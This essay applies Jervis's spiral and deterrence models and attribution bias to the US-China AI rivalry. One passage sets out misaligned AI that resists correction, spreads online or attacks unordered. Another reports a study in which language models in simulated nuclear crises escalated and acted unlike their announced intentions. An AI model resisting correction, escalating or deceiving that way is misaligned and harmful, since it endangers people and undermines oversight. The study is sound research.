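# The spiral model, enemy images and mirror imaging between rival AI programs

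## The security dilemma and the spiral model

In international relations, the spiral model describes how two states that want only to be safe can frighten each other into an arms race or a war. Each government sees its own weapons as a precaution and the other's as a threat. It responds by building more weapons, which confirms the other's fears. The American political scientist Robert Jervis (1940–2021) gave the model its standard form in 1976, during the Cold War. Scholars now apply this model and related ideas to the AI programs of the United States and China. An AI program here means a country's whole effort to build advanced AI, including the work of its companies, government and armed forces. AI raises a difficulty that battleships did not, because some of the danger may come from the technology itself rather than from the rival who owns it.

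### Anarchy and the security dilemma

In international relations, anarchy means that no authority stands above states to make and enforce laws, not that there is disorder. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, uses a story from Rousseau to show the consequences. A group of hunters can trap a stag if everyone stays at their post, and then all eat well. If one runs off after a rabbit, that hunter gets the rabbit and the rest get nothing. Every hunter's first choice is for all to stay, the second is to chase a rabbit while the others stay, the third is for everyone to chase rabbits, and the last is to stay while another leaves. Although all the hunters want the stag, one who suspects that another may leave has a reason to leave first. For states, the best outcome is general disarmament and the worst is to be disarmed among armed neighbours.

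The trust needed to cooperate depends on how bad the worst outcome is. Suppose there are two hunters, the four outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, and one hunter thinks the other will stay with probability p. Staying is then worth 4p + (1 − p) on average and leaving is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so staying is better once p passes one half. For a disarmed state, the worst outcome may be the loss of its independence. If that outcome is worth −10 instead of 1, staying is better only when p exceeds about 92 percent. The numbers are only an illustration, but they support Jervis's claim that fear of exploitation drives the dilemma most strongly. States find it hard to be that confident in each other, partly because a government that is content today cannot bind its successors.

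The security dilemma is that many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe, even when nobody wants a conflict. A householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars, as Jervis remarks, but a state can rarely protect itself without alarming its neighbours.

The political scientist John Herz coined the term in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Herz argued that groups living side by side without a common authority gather power to escape the power of others. This makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst. The British historian Herbert Butterfield described much the same predicament in 1951 without using the name. In *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, Booth and Wheeler (2008) read Herz as describing a structure of conflict between groups, and Butterfield as describing an inability to see how one's own peaceful intentions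 could look threatening to others. Butterfield also saw no prospect of leaders overcoming their mutual suspicion, a conclusion Herz did not share, according to *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'*, an article on Herz's thought.

The naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before 1914 shows both elements. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any fleet of that size could also raid a coast, cut off trade or isolate a colony. When Germany began to build a powerful navy, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that the two fleets were not alike. He argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this position half correct. The German navy was an instrument against Britain, but the British often overlooked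 that German colonies and trade were vulnerable to the British navy in every quarrel, whether or not Britain meant to exploit this.

A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis also cites, catches the habit of mind in a few lines. Its author, W. G. Nicholson, was comparing British and Russian railways towards Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. A British line would bring a "defensive advantage"; a Russian line would bring Russia an "offensive advantage". Nicholson considered what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, and concluded that Britain should build. The possibility that neither would build does not appear. (How far an observer can tell defensive from offensive equipment, which Jervis treated in the same article as a main influence on the severity of the dilemma, is a large subject of its own.)

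### The spiral model and the deterrence model

Jervis turned these ideas into two opposing models in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). Booth and Wheeler recount in H-Diplo's *Tribute to the Life, Scholarship, and Legacy of Robert Jervis* that the spiral model grew out of Butterfield's argument, and the deterrence model out of Herz's admission that the security dilemma did not explain every conflict. Herz thought Nazi Germany showed that the motive could be ambition rather than fear.

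The spiral model assumes that the rival wants security and is afraid. A threat makes such a rival more afraid, or angry, and it arms further or widens its aims. The state that made the threat concludes that it was too mild and makes another. MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* describes how this process can lead two sides with only minor differences into intense confrontation or war. A concession reduces the rival's fear and opens the way to settling differences that were bridgeable all along. The model therefore implies a policy of conciliation.

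Events in Korea in 1950 come close to this pattern. As American troops moved towards the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that China would not intervene, because the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) relates that when China did intervene, American leaders still believed it had had no reason for alarm, and so took the intervention as proof of unremitting hostility.

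In the deterrence model, the rival is aggressive and wants more than it admits. It takes a concession as a sign of weakness and infers that its threats worked, so it makes new demands backed by new threats. When the conciliatory side finally draws a line, the rival does not believe the warning, goes too far and sets off a war. An early, credible threat would have held it back, so the policy that follows is to stand firm and concede nothing under pressure. The usual example is the 1930s, when British and French leaders tried to satisfy Hitler, who still doubted in the summer of 1939 that Britain would fight.

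Each policy does harm if the other model is the true one. Firmness toward a frightened state produces the hostility it was meant to restrain. Conciliation encourages an aggressor to want more, and may hand over territory or resources that make its next demand easier to enforce. People who have settled on one model tend to overlook this. Richard Perle, then a Senate aide and later an assistant secretary of defense, argued that the United States should build up its arms if in doubt about Soviet intentions, because the arms would be necessary if the Soviets were aggressive and would waste only money if they were not. He left out the possibility that the build-up itself would make a cautious Soviet Union more hostile. Someone who trusts in conciliation can make a similar mistake by assuming that a rejected concession was merely wasted, when it may have taught the rival to ask for more.

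The MIT OpenCourseWare handout allows for cases in which threats and rewards would both work, and for others in which both would fail. But where only one of them works, a government has to know which kind of rival it faces, and it cannot observe this directly. Jervis concluded that supporters of the two models disagreed less about theory than about a particular state's intentions. Since a government may be wrong about its rival, it should look for a policy that combines firmness with credible reassurance and will not fail disastrously if the government is wrong. Jervis added that neither decision-makers nor academics had fully worked out how to do this.

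History supports the spiral model less neatly than its popularity suggests. Jervis warned that the spiral and deterrence models only approximate the world wars that inspired them. British and German judgments of each other before 1914 may have been broadly accurate, and the Second World War would have come even if Britain and Hitler had understood each other perfectly. Rising tension also does not prove that a spiral is at work. Hostility between the United States and Japan grew through the 1930s, up to the oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor. But on Jervis's reading, the exchange of threats mostly revealed an existing conflict of aims, since Japan would rather risk defeat than give up its dominance of China. Jervis still thought that states overestimate the hostility of others more often than they underestimate it. He based this judgment on cases, and scholars study conflicts far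 more than peaceful relations, so nobody knows the true proportions.

Critics also complain that the two models divide states too sharply into those that seek security and those that are greedy. Some states believe they can be secure only by expanding at others' expense. Japan is again hard to classify. Its leaders wanted control of Asian raw materials partly because they expected a war with the West, and in *Psychology and Security* Jervis doubts that better understanding or more skilful diplomacy would have removed the conflict. He later called the Cold War a "deep security dilemma", trying to describe rivals who had both real fears and an ideological quarrel.

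Scholars also use these terms inconsistently. Jervis told Wheeler in 2014 that he considered the security dilemma and the spiral model synonymous. Other teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare reserve "spiral model" for conflicts fueled by misperception, and treat the tragic spirals that come from security competition as something else. The narrower usage is more helpful because the two problems call for different remedies. A government can in principle correct a misperception, but if the structure of the situation is the cause, two governments that understand each other perfectly may still have to compete. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, defends a strong version of the structural view, arguing that great powers are always under the security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. On that argument, better mutual understanding between Washington and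 Beijing would not end the competition over AI.

### Danger from the rival and danger from AI

At the end of 2026, the strongest publicly available AI models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. The leading laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released, so the real gap is hard to judge from outside.

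Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing sees a security dilemma in the AI competition between the United States and China. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao (2025) points out that no binding international treaty governs AI and that each country doubts the other's intentions. American officials speak of winning the AI race and restrict exports of critical technology to China in the name of national security, while China sees these measures as an effort to contain it and preserve American hegemony. This description fits Herz's circle well, but it does not settle which of Jervis's models applies. Calling the rivalry a security dilemma assumes that both sides mainly want to be safe, and an American official who thinks that China wants dominance would reject that assumption.

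Xiao also mentions a different kind of risk, the loss of human control over the technology. The worry is misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. Developers train modern systems by rewarding the behaviour they want rather than by programming goals line by line, so a system may learn something unintended that also earned the reward. This is a nuisance in a weak system, but a very capable one with access to computer networks or weapons might resist correction and do large-scale harm.

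Such harm could reach beyond the country that built the system. If a laboratory in either country lost control of a system that could spread through the internet, people in both countries would face the consequences. A misaligned military system might also attack without orders, and the government it attacked would have little reason to believe that it was an accident. Researchers disagree about how likely any of this is. But a misaligned system could threaten its owner as well as its owner's enemies, a danger with no counterpart in the naval race, where a British battleship frightened Germans and protected Britons.

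A government may believe that the rival's AI is the danger, because the rival will use it to spy, coerce or fight. It may instead believe that AI itself is the danger, because a sufficiently capable system could escape control no matter who builds it. If the rival stopped all work on AI, a government that held only the first belief would consider the danger over, while one that held the second would think the risk might be lower but was still present in its own laboratories. A long lead over the rival is protection under the first belief, but under the second it may only mean that the accident happens at home. Some officials take an intermediate position, accepting that AI can escape control but expecting only the rival to be careless enough to let it happen, which still places the danger in the rival's systems.

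The two beliefs may both be true. Even an AI that obeys its makers perfectly would be dangerous in the hands of an aggressive government. A government that distrusts a rival has therefore not necessarily overlooked misalignment, and rivals who distrust each other can still recognise a shared danger. Xiao's example is the understanding between Xi Jinping and Joe Biden that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

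Four terms from psychology and intelligence analysis describe how judgments of a rival go wrong. Attribution bias is explaining one's own conduct by circumstances and a rival's similar conduct by its character. An enemy image is a fixed picture of a rival as hostile, calculating and untrustworthy, which shapes how people interpret anything they learn about it. In a mirror image, two rivals hold much the same unflattering picture of each other. Each thinks the other is worse than itself, and a researcher has to compare both sides' views to discover the resemblance. Mirror imaging, despite the similar name, is an analyst's error of assuming that a rival reasons and plans as the analyst's own side does.

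## Why defensive AI moves look offensive to a rival

Two governments can both prefer restraint in AI and still race each other. Jervis's 1978 article identifies two features of weapons that make such a race more or less likely, but AI is hard to classify on either one.

### Restraint as a gamble

Suppose the United States and China must each decide whether to hold back their most dangerous AI work or to race. If both hold back, each receives a payoff of 4. If both race, each receives 2. If only one races, it receives 3 and the other receives 0. Each country ranks the outcomes in the same order as a player in the stag hunt.

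With p again as the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. The two are equal when p is two-thirds, and racing is worth more when p is lower. A government that is 60 percent confident that its rival will hold back will therefore race, even though it would prefer that neither side raced. If the rival makes the same estimate, both race and each gets 2 instead of 4.

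The threshold depends on the payoffs. If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 3.5, perhaps because officials come to believe that a lead in AI would last, a state must be 80 percent confident that its rival will hold back before it should do the same. If instead the payoff for holding back alone rises from 0 to 1, perhaps because the state could catch up later, the threshold is 50 percent, as it was for the two hunters. Lowering the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 also lowers the threshold to 50 percent.

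Americans debating the hydrogen bomb disagreed about how dangerous a Soviet lead would be. Jervis recounts that opponents of a crash program thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive one, while supporters thought catastrophe was all but certain if the Soviet Union got the bomb first. They could have agreed about Soviet intentions and still reached opposite conclusions about the program. Geography had a similar effect after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, protected by the sea, could wait to see whether trouble on the Continent became a threat. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, felt it had to act early, which alarmed its neighbours.

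If racing alone is worth more than 4, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing then yields more whatever the rival does (more than 4 instead of 4 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if it races). Trust no longer helps, because a government certain of its rival's restraint would still gain by racing. Players who meet only once will both race. If they expect to keep meeting, restraint can become rational, since each can withdraw it when the other cheats. Jervis also suggests breaking one large bargain into many small ones, so that no single betrayal does much harm. That works only if there are later rounds, and officials who think the first state to build some very powerful system will dominate permanently don't expect any.

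Both governments might also come to see mutual racing as the worst outcome, perhaps because they expect it to end with an AI system that nobody can control, but this need not lead them to hold back. If each would still most like to race alone, they are playing Chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. Each government tries to convince the other that it will keep racing. A government that announces its fear of a catastrophe may only show its rival that it is likely to give way.

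### Four situations

How alarming a state's preparations look also depends on the weapons. Jervis's first variable is whether offence or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory or to protect one's own. If defence is cheaper, a state can answer a rival's build-up with a smaller one, and the arms race slows. A crisis is also less likely to become a war if striking first brings no benefit. The second variable is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell defensive forces from offensive ones. Together, the two variables produce four situations.

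| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous: states that want only security arm and behave like aggressors | A security dilemma exists, but states may still find compatible ways to be safe |
| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible and gives some warning | Doubly stable |

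Europe before 1914 comes closest to the doubly dangerous case. Its leaders expected a short war that would favour whoever attacked first, and they saw little difference between an army raised for defence and one raised for conquest. They were wrong about the fighting, because trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage, but their beliefs were enough to make the situation dangerous. Jervis argues that the continent would have been doubly stable if they had understood the technology they already had.

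Missile submarines show how it can help when a rival can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A state can use them to retaliate against an enemy's cities, but they are poor at finding and sinking the enemy's own submarines. A government that wants only to deter an attack can build as many as it likes and do without anti-submarine forces, and its rival can infer that deterrence is its only aim. The purpose of land-based missiles is harder to judge because they can also destroy the other side's missiles on the ground.

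At the disarmament conferences between the world wars, delegates disagreed over whether anyone could distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga thought the nature of a weapon depended on "which end of it you are looking at". John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that many cases are clear even if the line is blurred. Jervis mostly agrees with Simon, but even a clear case can mislead. Hitler's line of forts in the west could not invade anyone, but it could free German forces for use elsewhere.

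Observers can learn little about a country's intentions from its AI systems. A system that finds software flaws can help its owner repair its own networks or break into a rival's, and a foreign government that knows only that the system exists cannot tell which use the owner intends. Nobody knows whether AI will favour attack or defence overall. But officials who believe that the first country to reach a certain level of AI will dominate the rest are in much the same position as the generals of 1914, and their belief can start a race even if it is false.

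Scholars disagree about what offence and defence mean outside military contests. Restrictions on selling chips, for example, protect the seller's technology but also damage the buyer's industry. A short online essay, *Comparing AI Safety-Capabilities Dilemmas to Jervis’ Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, treats AI capabilities as the offence and AI safety as the defence. It places the world in Jervis's "doubly dangerous" situation, partly because outsiders cannot tell which of the two an organisation is investing in, but also says the analogy feels weak. One reason to doubt the analogy is that, unlike a fort, which stops an invader, a well-controlled AI system does not by itself stop a rival's system.

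### The trust dilemma over superintelligence

The belief that moving first would be decisive is strongest in arguments about superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine the case for an American crash program to build superintelligence before China does. They accept the case's assumptions and ask what else follows from them.

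The case for racing requires superintelligence to give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Capability would have to jump suddenly, because rivals could keep pace with gradual gains or intervene before the leader got too far ahead. The new system would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since its owner could not dominate a state that can still retaliate. And governments would have to understand all this, or they would have no reason to race.

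On those assumptions, Katzke and Futerman argue, racing is extremely dangerous. A nuclear-armed rival that sees the project coming has reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before the project succeeds. If it succeeds, an AI able to overpower a superpower's armed forces would threaten the state that built it as soon as that state lost control. In theory, the risk of losing control is highest during a sudden jump in capability, which the project requires. Even a controlled system would give a few people unprecedented power at home, probably more than a democracy could survive. The situation is therefore a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint to racing and will race only if it believes the other will. As in the stag hunt, confidence in the rival's restraint could solve it.

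The payoffs used earlier show where the argument might fail. Suppose racing alone is worth 6 if the government keeps control of the result and −10 if it loses control. If the government puts the chance of losing control at q, racing alone is worth 6 − 16q on average. When q is below 12.5 percent, this is more than the 4 from mutual restraint and the government is in a prisoner's dilemma; when q is above 12.5 percent, it is in a stag hunt. At 25 percent, it should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 50 percent likely to do the same.

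The figures are invented and hold the other payoffs fixed, but they show that two governments in the same race may be playing different games. A government that sees danger only in its rival's systems will set q close to zero for its own. It would then have no reason to stop, even with proof that the rival was holding back.

Katzke and Futerman also assume that states mainly want to survive. A government that wanted dominance for its own sake would put a higher value on being the only one to race, and might accept considerable risk to get it.

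They are optimistic about checking whether a rival keeps its word. They think a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and have little connection with the rest of the economy, and that verification has worked in the past under these conditions. That description fits a separate government project better than today's industry, where the companies that build the most capable models also sell AI to the public.

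### Telling civilian AI from military AI

Because AI is in general use, a foreign government has to judge a system's owner as well as the system. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, defines dual-use distinguishability as how easily a state can tell a technology's military applications from its civilian ones. Earlier writers looked mainly at the technology. The data, algorithms and computing power behind a large model suit almost any purpose, so a rival can learn little from them about the owner's plans. The technology alone also cannot explain why Taiwan's dominance in advanced chips troubles Washington less than China's technological rise does.

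Kot attributes this to how far a country's private firms must serve the state's aims and how closely its civilian and military industries are linked. A firm under the state's influence may have to hand over its technology. Where the armed forces routinely adopt commercial products, a civilian advance soon has a military use. Either way, foreigners have less reason to believe that a civilian purchase won't be put to military use.

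To test this, Kot traced American policy towards one country, China, from the founding of the People's Republic in 1949 to 2025. Kot used the strictness of American export controls to measure how threatening Chinese technology seemed, and relied mostly on English-language sources because the study was about American perceptions. Kot also used a language model to sort the official reasons for placing organisations on the Entity List, an American register of foreign organisations that exporters may not freely supply.

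In the 1980s it hardly mattered whether civilian sales to China could be distinguished from military ones, because the United States wanted a stronger China to balance the Soviet Union and even sold it military equipment. After the killing of protesters in June 1989, Washington imposed an arms embargo, but American companies still wanted Chinese customers. As a compromise, Washington approved sales to civilian buyers and refused those that would directly help the Chinese military. Under rules introduced in 1996, the limit on the power of computers sold without an export licence was three and a half times as high for civilian customers in China as for military ones. The distinction seemed workable because private business was growing in China at the time and arms makers were becoming commercial companies.

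Under Xi Jinping the Chinese government worked to join the civilian and military sectors through a strategy called military-civil fusion, and American restrictions multiplied. Between May 2019 and March 2025 the number of Chinese entries on the US Entity List for supporting China's military rose from 132 to 712, an increase that made up about two-thirds of all new Chinese entries. In October 2022 the United States went beyond listing suspect buyers and restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to all of China. Janet Yellen, then Treasury secretary, denied that the controls were meant to stifle China's economic and technological modernisation. The American analyst Gregory Allen thought their design would "choke off China's access to the future of AI."

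Kot's account supports the idea that each government's precaution looked like an attack to the other. The Chinese leadership had reason to use civilian technology in an army that lagged behind the American one, but this policy made every Chinese AI company look like a possible military supplier. American officials, who had reason to keep chips from that army, could no longer do so without also hitting civilian firms. Civilian and military industry in the United States are also hard to tell apart from Beijing. Kot cites research that found public and private institutions more deeply mixed in American defence innovation than in Chinese, and China has regarded the American system as both a threat and a model since the late 1990s. However, Kot studied only American perceptions, so the thesis cannot establish whether the same mechanism shapes Chinese perceptions of American moves as strongly.

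Hostility could also explain the pattern, since officials who have come to see China as an enemy will notice more military links and will also tighten controls, even if one does not cause the other. Kot warns against generalising from a single case, and accepts that other motives influenced some decisions, such as the listing of the telecommunications company Huawei during trade negotiations in 2019. American officials may also misidentify companies. The Defense Department took the phone maker Xiaomi off a separate list of Chinese military companies after Xiaomi sued. Still, a belief that officials could no longer tell the buyers apart explains why the United States moved from restricting named buyers to restricting the whole country, which hostility alone does not explain.

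### From ChatGPT to DeepSeek

A threatening move can come from a company as well as a government. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, follows a sequence that began when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a commercial product, in November 2022.

ChatGPT's success raised fears in China of losing ground to the United States in technology and strategy. It also raised concerns about ideology and the security of the regime, since a foreign system that answers questions on any subject is hard to censor. Chinese academics soon began writing about generative AI, which produces text and images, as a source of national power. *A Reshaped World*, by scholars at Huaqiao University, connects leadership in AI with productivity, influence over technical standards and control of information.

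The Chinese government responded to both fears. According to Zeng, it regulated generative AI to preserve stability at home while advancing the country's own capabilities. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives more weight to catching up. It describes a period when China prioritized economic stimulus and flexible regulation so that its companies could match OpenAI and Anthropic. In its account, the Communist Party uses technology for growth when China seems weak and tightens its control when China seems strong. Beijing could see both responses as defensive, one against foreign influence and the other against falling behind, but an American observer had more reason to notice the effort to catch up.

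Then the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that performed about as well as leading American ones at a fraction of the cost, which alarmed Americans in turn. Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, called it "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that started the space race in 1957. According to the Journal of Democracy, lawmakers and regulators in the United States and several other countries moved to block DeepSeek, mostly in government settings. In Zeng's account, this pushed the race into a more intense phase.

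DeepSeek succeeded despite the American ban on advanced chips. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* reports that some observers took this as proof that the controls were futile or even counterproductive. Others could equally use DeepSeek's success to argue for stricter controls. According to press reports mentioned by Kot, alleged ties between DeepSeek's researchers and the Chinese army may have motivated a further round of chip restrictions, although public evidence of such ties is limited.

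The starting point of an account affects which side seems to be reacting. If it begins with ChatGPT, China seems to be responding, but the American chip controls of October 2022 came several weeks earlier, and Kot traces the instability in technology relations back to the 1990s. A Chinese official can start with the chip controls and an American official with military-civil fusion, and each will conclude that the other side moved first. The sequence of events also does not rule out ambition on either side, because a government that hopes to get ahead may fund the same laboratories as one that fears falling behind.

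### Spirals with and without misperception

In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera complains that Jervis never spelled out what a spiral consists of, and distinguishes three kinds by their causes. One kind, the tragic spiral, requires no misperception. A government knows that its measures will provoke others but sees no other way to be safe.

Other spirals occur because a government wrongly believes that states usually yield to threats, so it makes more threats when its rival does not give way. Van Evera attributes this belief to Kaiser Wilhelm II and the American general Curtis LeMay, among others. The remedy is to learn that threatened states are more likely to resist than to join the stronger side.

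A spiral can also start inadvertently, when a government injures a rival's interests because it has not understood them. The American advance towards the Yalu is one of Van Evera's examples. Officials may also have forgotten past wrongs that the rival remembers, so that its hostility appears unprovoked. For this Van Evera recommends studying the rival's interests and perceptions, and being honest about one's own history. (Why people find this so difficult is a question for psychology.)

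The American chip controls could feed three kinds of spiral. If officials knew that the controls would harm and provoke China, but saw no other way to keep the chips from its army, the spiral is tragic. If they expected China to give in, and tightened the controls when it did not, they misjudged the effect of pressure. If they thought China would accept Yellen's assurance that its economy was not the target, they misjudged what China cared about. Officials in the same administration may have reasoned differently, so one policy can combine all three causes. Better understanding could correct the two mistaken beliefs, but ending a tragic spiral would require some other way for the United States to feel safe.

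### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers can't rerun a historical crisis with different leaders, but they can now put language models through invented ones. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models acted as the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers, one ahead in technology and the other in conventional forces.

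On each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, then predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, with options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to represent an accident. It told only that model, so the opponent saw the action without knowing whether it was intended.

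At least one side made nuclear threats or raised its nuclear alert in every game. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Games reached all-out nuclear war three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme moves. No model ever chose any of the eight kinds of concession or surrender available. The mildest option any model chose was a return to the starting position, in about 7 percent of moves. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, much as Van Evera's account of pressure would predict.

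Deadlines made a large difference. Against the other two models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games. It played cautiously in them, and its opponents learned to exploit this. With a deadline, it won six of eight games against them, and it used tactical nuclear weapons in every deadline game it played. Believing that an AI race has a finish line might put human leaders under similar pressure, though the games cannot show that it would.

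Some of the models recognised the dangers of escalating and of misreading a rival, but did not reliably act on this. Claude wrote that it might be underrating the risks of continued escalation, and on the same turn moved up to a threat of strategic nuclear attack. GPT-5.2 observed that the stakes and time pressure could bias it towards worst-case interpretations. In another game, it attributed Claude's habit of going further than announced to poor self-control, although Claude was doing this deliberately.

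These results are weak evidence about human governments. The scenarios included disputes over resources, alliances and the survival of regimes, so they did not isolate the case in which both sides want only security. Every game produced a winner, which may have discouraged concessions. Payne acknowledges that the effects of time pressure and story cannot be fully separated, because each deadline belonged to a particular scenario. The models may also have been imitating the books and articles about crises in their training data. Human leaders have sometimes backed down where these models did not. In 1962 Khrushchev offered to withdraw Soviet missiles from Cuba, and assured Kennedy that Moscow understood it could not attack the United States successfully.

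## Judging one's own motives and the rival's by different standards

Van Evera's remedy for an inadvertent spiral is to study how the rival sees things. Attribution bias makes governments less likely to do this, because a government that attributes its rival's moves to bad character won't think there is much to study. The bias comes from several ordinary judgments, most of which seem reasonable on their own.

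### How the bias builds up

Officials know their own government's fears firsthand because they have read the intelligence reports, sat through the arguments and seen which harsher options their leaders rejected. An American official who supports a larger AI program may remember it as a reluctant response to news of Chinese progress. But that official sees little of the equivalent discussions in Beijing and mostly sees their results, such as new data centres, military contracts and speeches about national strength.

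With so little other information, the official is likely to attribute those results to China's type of government. In psychology, the fundamental attribution error is giving too much weight to character and too little to circumstances when explaining what others do. *The Damocles Delusion* (Pomeroy, 2025) gives the example of an American who attributes Soviet weapons to evil intentions and overlooks the Soviet Union's need for security.

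The official may also assume that the rival knows it has nothing to fear. In a 1968 article, *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis proposed that governments that aren't hiding their intentions tend to think others see those intentions accurately. They rarely suspect that a rival is reacting to a much worse view of them. Jervis also thought that governments credit their own influence when a rival does what they want, and blame the rival's internal politics or ambitions when it doesn't.

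An official who wrongly assumes that a rival knows it is safe can reason correctly from that premise and become almost certain that the rival is hostile. As a made-up example, suppose an official thinks a rival is equally likely to be frightened or aggressive. An aggressive state would expand its AI program with a probability of 95 percent, and a frightened one with a probability of 90 percent. News of an expansion should then raise the official's estimate that the rival is aggressive from 50 to only 51 percent, since either kind of state would probably have expanded. But an official who believes the rival knows it is safe will think that a state wanting only security had little reason to expand, and may put that probability at 30 percent instead of 90. The same news then raises the estimate to 76 percent. After three expansions, treated as separate pieces of evidence, the estimate reaches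 97 percent, compared with 54 percent without the false assumption.

During a truce in 1967, American officials took the presence of North Vietnamese forces in South Vietnam as evidence that Hanoi still had aggressive intentions. They did not acknowledge that Hanoi could draw the same conclusion about the United States, which was sending in more troops and supplies at the time. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, takes this example from Jervis and adds a recent one. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China treated the visit as a provocation, and missiles landed near Taiwan and in Japan's exclusive economic zone. American leaders later remarked that each side tended to read too much into the other's actions and too little into its restraint, which is easy to miss because much of it consists of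 choosing not to act.

Some difference in standards is justified, because a government has better evidence about its own intentions than about a rival's. The mistake is to forget that the rival doesn't have the same evidence about the government's intentions.

### What the psychology supports

In 1971 the psychologists Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett suggested that this double standard is a general feature of human judgment, and that people explain their own actions by the situation but other people's actions by personality. Textbooks repeated the claim for decades, but in 2006 Bertram Malle pooled the results of 173 studies and found that the average difference between actors and observers was close to zero. The predicted difference did appear when people explained bad events, but it reversed for good events, which actors were more inclined than observers to credit to their own qualities.

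Malle's review weakens the idea that the bias comes simply from watching instead of acting. It weakens the argument about rival states less, because a rival's military build-up is a bad event from the observer's point of view. If the pattern carries over to governments, they might also give a rival little credit for good events. Chinese officials might attribute an American pause in training to technical trouble or public pressure, and American officials might attribute a Chinese one to a shortage of chips, while each government saw its own pause as proof that it acts responsibly.

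The tendency to explain behaviour by character also varies between cultures. Abbe reviews research in which Americans assumed a speaker believed the arguments in a speech even when they knew someone had paid the speaker to make them. In another experiment, participants predicted whether someone who had helped before would help again when it meant missing another commitment. Koreans used both the person's record and the circumstances, while Americans mostly disregarded the circumstances. In reports on murders, Chinese newspapers wrote more about the killer's situation, and American newspapers more about the killer's personality.

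Chinese participants have also done better at some simple tests of seeing what someone else sees. In one, a "director" tells the participant which objects to move on a grid, but some are hidden from the director. American students failed to fully account for the director's view in 24 percent of trials, while Chinese students almost never made this mistake. However, a similar test with British and Taiwanese participants found much the same biases in both groups, and a comparison of Americans and Chinese on 12 cognitive tasks found very few differences. Abbe's "East Asian" evidence also combines studies from China, Japan, Korea and Singapore, so it is weak evidence about any one of them.

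Experiments on the US-China rivalry suggest that Chinese observers are more prone than Americans to read American moves as evidence of bad character. If these general habits decided how people judge a rival state, we would expect the opposite.

### Matching experiments in China and the United States

*Perspective Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking* (Kertzer, Brutger and Quek, 2024) reports parallel survey experiments conducted on the Chinese and American publics in 2016. The researchers used two conflict scenarios, one in the South China Sea and one in Hawaii, and asked respondents about both countries' motives. To test a common remedy, they had some respondents consider the other side's perceptions before answering.

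Respondents in both countries attributed their own side's actions to defensive motives and the other side's to offensive ones. The bias was especially strong among the Chinese, who thought much worse of American intentions than Americans thought of Chinese ones. Because the two publics disagree about whether American actions are defensive, at least one of them is wrong about American motives, and the same is true of Chinese motives. The experiment is evidence of a double standard, but it can't show which public is wrong in either case or how much distrust each country deserves.

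Asking respondents to take the other side's perspective had opposite effects in the United States and China. When the rival took a step to calm the situation, Americans who had considered the Chinese point of view were more willing to respond in kind. Chinese respondents who had considered the American point of view became more inclined to escalate, because they saw the American step as a sign of weakness. Kertzer and colleagues conclude that many scholars overstated the benefits of perspective taking as a way out of the security dilemma, and that it can backfire when people feel the rival threatens their identity or goals.

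The reason lies in what people bring to the exercise. Nobody can look into a foreign government's mind, so people who try to take its perspective have to imagine one, using what they already believe about it. Suppose the United States cancels a naval patrol. A Chinese respondent who believes that Washington is worried about an accident will imagine American officials hoping for a similar gesture. One who believes that Washington wants to dominate Asia will imagine officials who have run into resistance and pulled back for now, and will conclude that more resistance would work better. Both have made the effort, and each has ended up more confident in a belief held from the start. (How a settled picture of an enemy shapes the reading of later evidence is a subject of its own.)

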